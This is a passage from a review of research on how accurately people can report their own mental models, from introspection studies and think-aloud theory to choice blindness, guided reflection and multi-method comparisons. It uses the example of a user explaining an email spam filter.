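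| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about their judgements of intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to matter. The observers were just as accurate about those judgements, with a correlation of 0.98, and about as inaccurate as the readers about the others. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a correct report counts only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is similar to asking whether Dana's interview agrees more with her own card sort than with a stranger's.

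The correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Each one compares averages for only five details, so the 95% confidence interval around the −0.31 for liking runs from about −0.94 to 0.79. Averages also hide differences between people. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, both could report this correctly even though the average effect was zero. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

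Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had largely chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that their new data could reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted to hear.

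*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tested whether shoppers knew what caused their decision, not whether they knew how they had made it. A shopper might correctly remember comparing the weave of each pair from left to right without knowing that the order had influenced the choice.

### Better access than the older experiments suggest

To test whether people know how they make choices, researchers need an estimate of each person's way of choosing that doesn't rely on self-report. In *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether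 they had used any of three shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices to estimate the weights and shortcuts each person had used, and compared these estimates with the reports.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
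| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported all their shortcuts correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on one attribute, and they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. But accuracy stayed high without them (third row of the table). Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

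Morris and colleagues then ran a more demanding version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Another 421 people each saw all the choices one of the original participants had made and tried to work out that person's weights and shortcuts. The researchers paid these observers for accuracy but had not paid the people who made the choices. The choosers' average correlations were still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers knew something about their own decisions that observers couldn't infer from general knowledge, or even from the choices themselves.

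Accurate self-reports might not come from introspection. Morris and colleagues point out that people may instead remember how they chose homes in the past, or have theories about their own tastes that no observer would share. They consider this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics they measured explained the variation.

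The task made accurate reporting easier than it often is in daily life. The participants saw every attribute named in a table, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers had no table that listed position on the counter. So people may be able to report how they used information they attended to, but still miss an influence they never considered.

In a college thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) reports much poorer self-knowledge. Of 471 people who made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that had mattered most in their choices. Picking at random would succeed 11% of the time. However, 27 choices are few for estimating the importance of nine attributes, and a small error in the estimate can change which attribute comes first. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from unreliable measurement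 rather than poor self-knowledge.

### Reporting thoughts during a task

Three years after Nisbett and Wilson's article, *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed a theory of which reports researchers can trust. When people work on a task, the information they are attending to is in short-term memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds. People can report this information while it is there, and can sometimes retrieve it from long-term memory soon afterwards. If they never attended to something, they have no memory of it to report, so they have to infer an answer when a researcher asks about it.

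Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal report. At level 1, people say aloud words that are already in their minds, as when they mutter the steps of a sum. At level 2, they put into words something they were thinking of in another form, such as an image. At level 3, they do extra mental work before they speak, such as picking out thoughts of a certain type or finding reasons for what they did. Only level 3 should change the course of their thinking, because it requires them to attend to information they would otherwise have ignored.

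This theory explains many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected. In one experiment, participants took a series of electric shocks, and an interviewer then told each of them that he had taken more than average and asked why. Participants could not have answered from memory, because they had not compared themselves with the others while taking the shocks. Other interviewers asked people how they would have reacted under different conditions, so there was no actual reaction to remember. In many of the studies, enough time passed before the question for the relevant thoughts to have left short-term memory.

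In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. The person then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even these people remembered the hint's effect, because others who had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that people for whom the solution came in a single step didn't report the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. Perhaps the people who described more steps had intermediate thoughts to remember, while the others went straight from the swinging cord to the answer.

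The two articles disagree less than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and often know the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that their theory predicts people can report exactly this information.

When people report such information at the time, their reports usually match what they do. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement. The reason fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another experiment, people said which rule they were following and then placed the card accordingly on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. These tasks suited self-report because the rules were simple and people were deliberately trying them out. Dana, however, may never formulate a rule when she glances at a message and leaves it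 in junk.

Accurate reports can also leave a lot out. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people learned to recognise examples of a concept, wrote down the rule they were using and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again from their written rules, and strangers sorted them from the same rules. The learners' second sorts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorts than with their own first sorts, so they had evidently known more than they wrote down. But the rules averaged only about eight words, and the learners may have left some of their knowledge out because they were asked for a rule instead of a fuller account.

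Practice also makes reports less complete, because people stop attending to steps that have become automatic. If Dana has cleared her junk folder every morning for ten years, her think-aloud may contain less about the filter than a new user's would. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a record of someone's thinking aloud "is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". So if Dana doesn't mention links, the researcher can't conclude that she thinks they are irrelevant.

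### Whether thinking aloud changes performance

A think-aloud would be of limited use if talking changed the thinking it was meant to reveal. Reporting is called "reactive" when it changes performance. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 comparisons, with nearly 3,500 participants, between people who reported their thoughts during a task and people who did the same task in silence.

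Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (r = −0.03), but performance improved when researchers asked people to describe or explain what they were doing. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this difference between voicing a thought and having to produce an explanation. Reporting also tended to slow people down, so researchers who use response times as evidence of a mental model shouldn't collect them during a think-aloud.

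Thinking aloud may impair performance on some tasks even though its average effect is close to zero. Some experimenters have found that talking makes people worse at recognising faces or solving insight problems, where much of the thinking may not be in words. Unchanged performance also doesn't show that a report is complete, since people can leave out many of their thoughts without doing the task any differently.

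For research on mental models, the improvement from explaining is probably the bigger concern. Thinking aloud should leave Dana's understanding of the filter mostly unchanged, but repeatedly asking her why each message went to junk could improve it, as teach-back can. Confidence ratings can also improve or impair performance on some tasks, so adding them to a prediction task carries some risk. A researcher who wants to use several methods with Dana could start with the think-aloud and leave questions that require explanations until the end.

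### Reporting beliefs about a system

The stocking experiment does not apply directly to mental models. Shoppers who explain their choice by the quality of the stockings are wrong about the cause, but they have told the interviewer something about what they think makes people prefer stockings. Nisbett and Wilson themselves assume that people can express their causal theories, because they trace the mistaken reports to those theories. When a researcher asks Dana why the filter put a message in junk, the researcher wants her theory, even if it is wrong.

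One part of Nisbett and Wilson's argument does apply here. They suggest that people without a ready-made theory can form one on the spot from whatever seems to go together, much as the person in Leiser's interview about colds did. To find out whether Dana held a belief before the interview, a researcher needs other evidence, such as whether she acts on the belief or gives the same answer a week later.

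### Overestimating how well one understands a device

People can also be wrong about how much they understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, called one such error the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood a long list of things, including zips, locks and helicopters. They then wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how a few of these worked and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and reconsidered how much they had known.

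People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. They had learned nothing new about the devices, so the lower ratings suggest that they had noticed gaps in what they knew. Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion was far stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts, procedures or stories. It was strongest for devices with visible parts, perhaps because people mistake what they could work out by looking at a device for what they already know.

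This experiment comes closest, of those described so far, to testing reports of a mental model. A person's rating of their own structural model is weak evidence of how detailed that model is. The smaller illusion for procedures suggests that people judge their functional models more accurately, so Dana may be right that she knows how to retrieve a message but wrong that she knows how the filter chose it. However, the participants' written explanations exposed the gaps that their first ratings had hidden. *Measures for explainable AI* accordingly treats asking people to express their understanding as a way to correct their overconfidence.

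Even a detailed account may be more dependable in some parts than in others. In *An Experimental Investigation Comparing the Effects of Case Study, Management Flight Simulator, and Facilitation on Mental Models*, Shields cites a ranking by Peter Senge and Jay Forrester, who studied how managers understand organisations. In their view, people describe a system's structure and policies fairly consistently, are more often mistaken in explaining its past behaviour, and are least reliable in predicting what it will do next. This ranking partly reflects how accurate people are about the system, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean that a manager misreported their mental model. The model itself may be wrong, or the manager may have failed to work out its consequences in their head.

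### Controlling a system without being able to answer questions about it

People might also learn to operate a system without acquiring knowledge they can report. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied this with two computer simulations. In one, the learner managed a sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce each turn, and tried to bring output to a target and keep it there. In the other, the learner chose how friendly to be towards a simulated person, on a scale from "very rude" to "loving", and tried to make him stay "very friendly". The same hidden rule governed both. For the factory, with workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, it was:

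new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

The rule is short but makes the factory surprisingly hard to control. Suppose output is 6 and the target is 9. Ignoring the random part, a workforce of 9 would hold output at 9 once it got there, because 18 − 9 = 9. But a learner who chooses 9 straight away gets 18 − 6 = 12. If they then keep the workforce at 9, output falls to 18 − 12 = 6 and continues to alternate between 12 and 6. Choosing 7 or 8 at the start would have brought output to 8 or 10, within 1 of the target.

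After the task, Berry and Broadbent gave learners a written questionnaire to measure what they could report. It included questions about how the system would respond in particular situations. Across three experiments, the researchers varied the amount of practice, whether learners received verbal instruction, and whether learners had to talk while they worked.

| Condition | Control of the system | Answers to questions |
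|---|---|---|
| More practice | Improved | No change |
| Verbal instruction | No change | Improved |
| Talking during the task | No change | No change |
| Instruction and talking together | Improved | – |

Practice and instruction thus had opposite patterns of effects. Berry and Broadbent even found that people who ran the factory better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Many psychologists took this as evidence of implicit learning, in which people acquire knowledge that they can use but can't put into words. Dienes and Berry (1997) likewise concluded in a review that people can learn to control such systems without being able to freely describe to others how to make the decisions.

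These results make functional models harder to elicit, because people in the experiments could know how to use the system without knowing how it behaves, and vice versa. A skilled user could therefore seem ignorant in an interview, and a newly instructed user could answer a questionnaire correctly without yet being able to apply that knowledge. But learners who received instruction and talked through the task did control the system better, so knowledge that people could put into words could affect control when something prompted them to use it.

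Later researchers objected that the questions may have missed what the good controllers had learned. Someone who controls the factory well keeps output close to the target and rarely sees what happens at other levels. The factory has 12 possible workforces and 12 possible outputs, so a questionnaire could ask about 144 combinations. A learner who holds both workforce and output between 8 and 10 sees only nine of them. A poor controller, whose output swings between extremes, sees many more. Two experiments supported this explanation. Better controllers had encountered fewer of the system's possible changes, and people who had encountered more of them could answer more questions.

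On this reading, the negative correlation doesn't require two separate kinds of learning. The good controllers may have been able to describe the few situations they knew well, but the questionnaire covered others. Some of what they had learned may still have been hard to put into words, since a low score on badly chosen questions can't show whether it was. A fairer test for Dana would begin with messages like those she sees every morning. If she can't say what the filter does with an invoice in Portuguese, that may be because she has never received one.

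## Studies of guided reflection on a task

Guided task reflection starts from something the person has just done or seen, unlike Berry and Broadbent's questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues claim that guided reflection lets people report how they understand a system.

That claim could mean that people say more, that what they say is more accurate, or that it is closer to the mental model they had before anyone asked. These are easy to confuse. Suppose Dana is asked how the filter works and says only that it looks for dodgy words. She then goes through her junk folder with a researcher, talks for ten minutes, and decides that links probably count too. She has said more, and her account is more accurate because links do affect the score. But if links first occurred to her when she looked at the dentist's message, she has described the model she had by the end of the session, which may differ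 from the one she used that morning.

### What the guidance consists of

The researcher usually begins with one concrete episode, such as the dentist's message landing in the junk folder. In *Micro-entries*, a proposal for tracking users' mental models over time, Block and Ragan warn that people overgeneralise and forget details in interviews that lack this kind of context.

A replay of the episode saves the person from having to remember what happened. It can also prompt them to describe changes of mind, such as "at first I thought...". But it shows only events, so the person still has to remember what they were thinking. Block and Ragan point out that users of data systems can quickly forget or misremember this.

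In cued retrospection, the researcher asks probe questions just after the task. For Dana, they might be:

| Subject of the probe | Sample probe |
|---|---|
| The episode | What did the filter do with the dentist's message? |
| Parts | Can you describe the main components or steps in the filter? |
| Causes | What do you think led it to put this message in junk? |
| Alternatives | What would it have done if the dentist had been in your address book? |
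| Failures | Can you imagine a message that it would get wrong? |
| Justification | What makes you think so? |

The probes about parts and failures follow Hoffman and colleagues' examples. Asking every user the same questions makes the answers easier to compare, but users can infer from the questions what a good answer contains. Dana may never have thought of the filter as having parts until someone asked her to describe them.

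### Choice blindness and the guided interview

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested a much longer form of guidance by adding it to a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues. In the original experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed them a photo and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photo they had rejected.

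People immediately noticed that the photo they had chosen had been swapped only 13% of the time, or 26% if later signs of noticing are included. Otherwise, they explained a choice they had not made, which Johansson and colleagues called choice blindness. Explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were. Johansson and colleagues took this to mean that even people who received the right photo were saying what they believed they had done, without knowing how they had really chosen.

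Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 management and engineering students. After two of the three swaps, the experimenter asked, as in the original, why the student had chosen the photo. After the other swap, the photo stayed face down while the student answered questions for 17 to 45 minutes.

The interviewer first helped the student recall the moment when the photos appeared, including the sound of the experimenter's voice. The interviewer then asked questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "And then?", which took the student through the choice in finer and finer steps. If the student began to talk about faces or choices in general, the interviewer led them back to this particular choice. The interviewer never asked "why", because Petitmengin and colleagues think the word prompts people to justify a choice instead of describing it. Other forms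 of guided reflection rely on asking for a justification.

At the end, the student turned the photo over. The researchers counted a swap as detected if the student noticed it then or recognised it when questioned after the experiment.

| | After the interview | Without the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed on seeing the photo | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Mentioned it later, unprompted or as soon as the experimenter revealed the trick, and identified the photo | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
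| Gave weaker signs of having noticed | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Did not detect the swap | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

The students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. The lower figure is close to the 36% that Johansson and colleagues found when people had unlimited time to choose, as these students did. The samples were small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

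Students also said far more in the interviews, averaging 2,900 words compared with 208 without one. Without an interview, they mostly named features they liked or feelings that a face gave them. One student explained that the eyes of a woman had attracted her, though she had in fact rejected that woman's photo. After an interview, students also described how they had compared the faces. Some said they had kept one face in mind and laid it over the other like a tracing.

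### Other explanations for the difference

A person who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two computer-based versions of the experiment, with 64 participants in total. In the version with colour photographs, people objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, and afterwards they correctly picked out 83% of those they had not objected to. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, which suggests surprise.

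In the version with faces, which is closer to Petitmengin and colleagues' experiment, people later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They also wrongly picked about 9% of the trials without a swap, so some of the 29% were probably guesses. Reluctance to speak up is unlikely to fully explain choice blindness. In the online experiment reported in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, people still accepted options they hadn't chosen after the researchers had told them to look out for false ones.

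Still, the interview may have made students readier to contradict the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Petitmengin and colleagues think the interview gave students more confidence in their own memory. But they asked every student about swaps at the end, which gave those who had kept quiet another chance to report one. Reluctance to speak up therefore explains the gap in the first row of the table better than it explains the gap in the total.

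A more serious problem is that the interviewer kept asking students to picture the two faces. Students who had no interview were looking at the wrong photo while they answered, and nobody encouraged them to picture the right one. Petitmengin and colleagues attribute the higher detection rate to this repeated recall, and the richer descriptions to the number of questions. They then argue that the descriptions are reliable, because students who detected the swap must have remembered the moment of choice. But a student could remember the face and still be wrong about what made it attractive. To test whether picturing the faces is enough to explain the detection rate, the researchers would need a group that spent half an hour picturing the photos without being asked how they had chosen. If that group also detected 80% of the swaps, the detection rate would not be evidence that the descriptions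 were accurate.

Petitmengin and colleagues discuss four descriptions by students who missed the swap after an interview, and call three of the descriptions particularly detailed, rich and consistent. They consider consistency a strong sign that a description is authentic, and suggest that these students had chosen by feeling and so had no clear image of the face to compare with the photo. That may be right, but it means that someone who gives a detailed, consistent account of a choice can still fail to notice that the photo shows the wrong person.

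The interviewer also knew which photos had been swapped, because the same person ran the experiment and the interviews. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this kept their experiment close to the original, and that the recordings would reveal any hints about the faces. However, a transcript wouldn't reveal an encouraging tone. *Neurophenomenology revisited* describes a stricter arrangement, the "double blind interview". The participant briefly sees a crowded display, from which people can usually report only about four items. An interviewer who has never seen the display then tries to help them recall more, and the researcher can check their answers against the display.

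Sparby, Lumma and colleagues (2021), in *First-person access to decision-making using micro-phenomenological self-inquiry*, tried to repeat the result without an interviewer. They gave untrained participants a written guide for questioning themselves, but did not find the improvement that Petitmengin and colleagues had found. They suggest that the guide may have been ineffective, that people may need training to question themselves, or that the earlier experiment had a methodological weakness. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it suggests that a list of good questions may not be enough.

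### Methods built for AI systems

In an after-action review, a debriefing method from the US Army, a team discusses what it meant to do, what happened and why. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues adapted the method for people who assess AI agents and called it AAR/AI. In a controlled experiment in 2022, they asked people with relevant knowledge to look for faults in an agent. Those who followed AAR/AI found more of the faults than those who did not, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real.

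*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents software for a similar review after a person and an AI agent have worked together. It plays synchronised videos of the task from both points of view, beside a timeline that can include the agent's states, actions and beliefs. In one example, the person sees the agent still chopping wood when they already have enough logs to build a house. The person can then ask a language model which phase of the agent's decision procedure was running at that moment. A researcher may learn from the question what the person had not understood, but the answer immediately changes the person's understanding.

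Any review of this kind covers only a few episodes. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, describe an earlier study in which participants had two hours and saw 14 decisions by an agent that had trained for 30,000 episodes. Before each decision, participants predicted which of four actions the agent would take. Nearly everyone was right about some decisions and almost nobody about others, so how well users seem to understand the agent depends heavily on which decisions the researcher selects.

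Block and Ragan's micro-entries spread reflection over a whole session. While people use a system, the software repeatedly prompts them with "what pattern do you notice?" and then asks for an explanation. It timestamps each answer and keeps earlier versions when people revise them. In Block and Ragan's hypothetical example, a user named Shelly is looking for mistakes in an image classifier. Fourteen minutes in, she wonders whether a tench is a person or a fish, because the classifier's features for "tench" include fingers and human faces. A minute later, she decides it is a fish. At 20 minutes, she suggests that the classifier learned from photos of anglers holding up their catch. An interview at the end might have recorded only this last idea. Block and Ragan had not tried the method on real users or compared it with others.

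ShadowBox Lite is quicker. The user reads a question, such as how a car's cruise control works, together with a proposed explanation, lists what is good and bad about the explanation, and then compares that list with an expert's. In Hoffman and colleagues' example, one entry is the correct point that the cruise control has to know how fast the car is going, and another is that the explanation is too technical. The example is an illustration, with no participants or results, and they warn that the method may not reveal a person's whole model. The proposed explanation also gives the user concepts and vocabulary. If Dana reads that the filter "adds up a score" and agrees, the researcher can't tell whether she already thought so. Anything she says after seeing the expert's list may also come from the expert.

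### Whether guidance creates the understanding it records

The main objection to guided reflection is that people may work out their understanding during the session, as Leiser's interviewee seems to have done with colds.

Research on learning supports this worry. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues gave eighth-grade pupils a text about the human circulatory system. They asked one group to explain each sentence as they read, and another to read the text twice. The pupils who explained learned more. Those who explained the most all formed a correct mental model of the system, but many of those who only read the text did not. Hoffman and colleagues add that explaining helps whether people do it unprompted or at an instructor's request, and that learners also benefit from explaining experts' answers. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, cite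 similar findings for complex systems and devices.

Chi's pupils had a text to learn from, but Dana would have only her own beliefs if a researcher just asked her how the filter works. Like the people in the experiment on the illusion of explanatory depth, she might notice gaps in her knowledge without being able to fill them. A replay gives her something to learn from too. As she looks through the wrongly junked messages, she may see that they all contain links.

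Repeated questioning doesn't always produce visible learning. Dodge and Burnett report no evident improvement over the 14 decisions in their group's study, and they attribute this to how little of the agent the participants had seen. But some decisions were much harder to predict than others, so a modest improvement would have been difficult to detect.

Designers may welcome it when people learn during the session, and Block and Ragan intend their prompts to help people build a clearer model. But they borrowed the idea of frequent measurement partly from studies of children's development, where researchers assume that measuring doesn't affect the behaviour under study. Prompts that improve people's understanding violate that assumption. For example, Shelly might never have thought of her idea about the anglers if the software hadn't kept prompting her for explanations.

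Practitioners of guided interviews accept part of the objection. *The lived experience of remembering a ‘good’ interview*, which concerns the same tradition as Petitmengin and colleagues' method, describes putting an experience into words as an intervention. On this view, the person re-enacts the original experience rather than fully recovering it, and notices things they missed the first time. Tewes (2023), in *Micro-Phenomenology as Experientially Based Access to Consciousness*, likewise says that the way an experience appears and the words for it depend on constant interaction between interviewer and interviewee.

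One of Petitmengin and colleagues' transcripts shows how hard it can be to tell recall from invention. A student who had chosen a face in two seconds talked about the choice for seventeen and a half minutes. He first reported saying to himself that the other woman would need something to compete with this one. When the interviewer asked whether he had said this in his head or something else had happened, he called it a reflex. He later said that he had put no words to it and had felt "pure emotions". The questions may have helped him correct a careless first answer, or they may equally have led him to replace one plausible story with another.

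### Leading questions and the interviewer's skill

Petitmengin and colleagues' interviewers try to ask questions that direct attention without supplying an answer, which is difficult. They asked the same student whether he looked at the whole face or part of it, and whether the light fell on all of the face. Neither question favours an answer, but both assume that he noticed such things in two seconds.

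Questions about AI systems can assume more. Block and Ragan mention "When did you make the mistake?" as a prompt for finding faulty reasoning during a replay, but this question reveals that there was a mistake. "Why did the filter distrust this link?" would reveal to Dana both that the filter checks links and that it treated this one as suspicious. A neutral "why" can also cause problems. Block and Ragan repeat Norman's warning that people may "feel compelled to give a reason, even if they did not have one", and add that users may offer the model they think the researcher expects.

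Skilled interviewers avoid some of these errors, but relying on skill makes results harder to reproduce. In Petitmengin and colleagues' method, the interviewer has to judge from signs such as slower speech and an unfocused gaze whether someone is reliving the moment. One badly chosen question can break the person's concentration. Fixed written probes reduce differences between interviewers, but they don't allow follow-up on unexpected answers. A study with several interviewers could estimate how much of the variation in people's accounts comes from who asked the questions.

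### What a test of the earlier model would need

The best-supported finding is that guidance makes people say more. But Petitmengin and colleagues' interviews lasted up to 45 minutes, while the ordinary explanations lasted about a minute, so we can't tell how much of the extra material came from the type of questions and how much from the extra time. There is also some evidence that guidance helps people detect swapped photos and an agent's faults more accurately. However, the people who used AAR/AI could have learned about the agent during the review, so their success doesn't show that they expressed what they already knew.

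The choice-blindness experiment comes closest to testing whether guidance recovers something from before the session, because the student had already chosen a photo and the interview could not change that choice. But the interview recovered a memory of a photo, and none of these studies compares a guided account of a system with an independent record of what the same person believed about it beforehand.

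To get such a record, a researcher could ask Dana and many other users to predict where 20 messages will go, without feedback and without explaining their answers. The researcher would then divide the users at random into three groups:

- One group goes through a guided reflection.
- Another answers a single open question about the filter, with the same time to talk.
- A control group spends that time on an unrelated task.

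Everyone then predicts where the filter will send 20 comparable new messages. If the guided group's predictions change more than the control group's, the guidance has probably changed their mental models. The open-question group would show how much of that change comes from just talking about the filter.

To test whether guidance reveals the model a person had earlier, a researcher could ask judges to read each person's account and work out what that person predicted in the first round, without knowing which group the person was in. If guidance does reveal the earlier model, the judges should be more accurate with guided accounts than with answers to the open question. Their answers should also match the predictions of the person who gave the account better than those of someone else. The interviewers must not see the first predictions. Because making predictions might affect what people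 say, some users in the guided and open-question groups should skip the first round so that the researcher can compare their accounts with the others'.

Suppose Dana first predicts that a friend's message full of links will reach her inbox. In the guided session, she says that links count against a message, whoever sent it. A judge who reads this would expect her to have predicted that the message would go to junk. Her account now describes the filter more accurately, but it has moved away from her original belief.

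## Studies that used several methods on the same people

Few researchers have used several methods on the same people and compared the results to see whether the methods converge. Hoffman and colleagues cite one such experiment as evidence that methods can converge, but it found very little convergence.

### Three tasks with twenty driving terms

Evans, Jentsch and Hitt (2001), in *Mental Model Assessments*, gave 36 people three tasks about driving. Each person rated how closely pairs of terms were related, drew a concept map, and sorted the terms into piles. The researchers analysed the ratings with Pathfinder. All three tasks used the same 20 terms, so a person's results could not differ between tasks merely because they had mentioned different concepts. The researchers used all six possible task orders and assigned people to them at random.

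They then calculated the average correlation between the same driver's results on the three tasks, and the average correlation between different drivers' results on the same task. They describe the agreement within a driver as "very low", and it was lower than the agreement between drivers. Campbell and Fiske had found a similar pattern in the schoolchildren's scores, which depended more on the method than on the trait.

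Drivers know many of the same things, so different people should agree to some extent. But shared knowledge should also help the methods agree. If everyone knows that wet roads lengthen braking distances, that connection should appear in both a person's map and their ratings. Either each task brought out a different part of what people knew, or the format of the task shaped their answers.

We can't tell from these two averages whether the methods captured anything particular to the individual. To find out, a researcher would also have to compare one person's ratings with another person's card sort, as in the earlier example of Dana and Omar.

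Task order also affected the results. Someone who starts by sorting the terms into "parts of the car" and "road conditions" may then draw a map with those two clusters, while someone who starts with the map may think first about what causes accidents. With about six people in each order, the experiment was too small to establish reliably how any particular order affects the results.

*Measures of Cognitive Structure* (Perkins, 1978) describes a 1965 study of physics teaching by P. E. Johnson. Students took a problem-solving test and a word-association test, in which they wrote the words that each physics term brought to mind. Good problem-solvers generally produced more associations between the concepts than poor ones did. But when the problem-solving test came first, the poorer solvers gave more responses to some of the concepts, which brought them closer to the good solvers. The problems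 may have reminded them of connections they would not otherwise have mentioned.

### The citations for convergence

Hoffman and colleagues cite the driving experiment to support their claim that methods can converge, but the experiment found low convergence, which is evidence against the claim. One such result doesn't prove that methods never converge. A table in their 2018 paper gives "Pathfinder" as another name for card sorting, although Evans and colleagues had treated Pathfinder ratings and card sorting as separate methods and tested whether they agreed. The 2023 version of the table drops the second name but keeps the citation for convergence.

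The other source Hoffman and colleagues cite is van der Veer and Melguizo (2003), a review of mental models in human-computer interaction. Elsewhere in the same papers, they cite it for card sorting and teach-back. They don't name any finding or experiment from the review that shows methods converge, and the review's support for that claim is only as good as the experiments it describes.

Hoffman and colleagues' advice to use more than one method fits the evidence better. They support it with a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, in which people who drew more adequate diagrams did not do better on a prediction task. Hoffman and colleagues list both diagrams and prediction tasks as ways to elicit mental models, so this is a case in which two methods did not agree.

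### Reports of agreement

*Convergence Or Divergence Of Expert Mental Models* (Fiore, Fowlkes and Martin-Milham, 2000) found much better agreement between methods than the driving experiment did a year later. It studied how instructors understood the behaviours that go with situation awareness, which means keeping track of what is happening around you and what it is likely to lead to. The instructors judged these behaviours on different measures of how people organise their knowledge. The measures agreed substantially about how closely the concepts were related, while groups of experts agreed less with each other, so the choice of expert seems to have mattered more here than the choice of method.

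The instructors may have had more settled models because they taught these behaviours, whereas most drivers have never had to think about how twenty driving terms fit together. The measures may also have had more in common, since Fiore and colleagues compared judgements of relatedness, while a concept map can include causes and sequences.

Agreement between methods could also depend on whether researchers compare individuals or group averages. Averaging a group's answers largely cancels out individual errors and quirks. Suppose that two instructors' ratings correlate at 0.30 on average. The average of ten instructors' ratings would then have a reliability of (10 × 0.30) / (1 + 9 × 0.30), or about 0.81. Two methods could therefore agree well about a group even if they agreed poorly about each member, which would be of little use to a researcher who wants to know what one person thinks.

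An earlier claim that methods agree has weaker support. In 1975, Richard Shavelson and George Stanton asked two curriculum experts who had written lessons on a mathematical topic to take a word-association test, draw a graph with labelled lines between similar concepts, and sort cards. The researchers turned the results into tree diagrams and concluded that the trees from word association and graph drawing corresponded closely. They then reported similar agreement for trainee mathematics teachers.

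Perkins points out that they judged this correspondence by eye and calculated no correlations. She saw no greater difference between the trees they called dissimilar than between those they called similar. Their claim of convergence also covers only two of the three methods they tried, because they left out card sorting after finding that a small number of cards in only two piles gave them too little to analyse.

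Perkins's own experiment raises a different doubt about agreement between methods. She had 100 students read two passages and take word-association and graph-drawing tests on each. For one group, she designed the first passage to teach the links between key concepts without requiring students to understand the material. This could make the students' answers match the structure of the text, yet they recalled little of the second passage. Two methods that record which words go together might therefore agree about someone who has only learned the associations by rote. If Dana had memorised that "threshold" goes with "junk folder", both her ratings and her card sort might include the link even if she couldn't use it to predict where a message will go.

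### Similarity between teammates

Most of the other comparisons come from research on teams. Team researchers want to know how similar teammates' mental models are, because people who understand a task the same way should anticipate each other's actions more easily. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), who combined the results of many such studies, call measurement the "thorn in the side" of this research.

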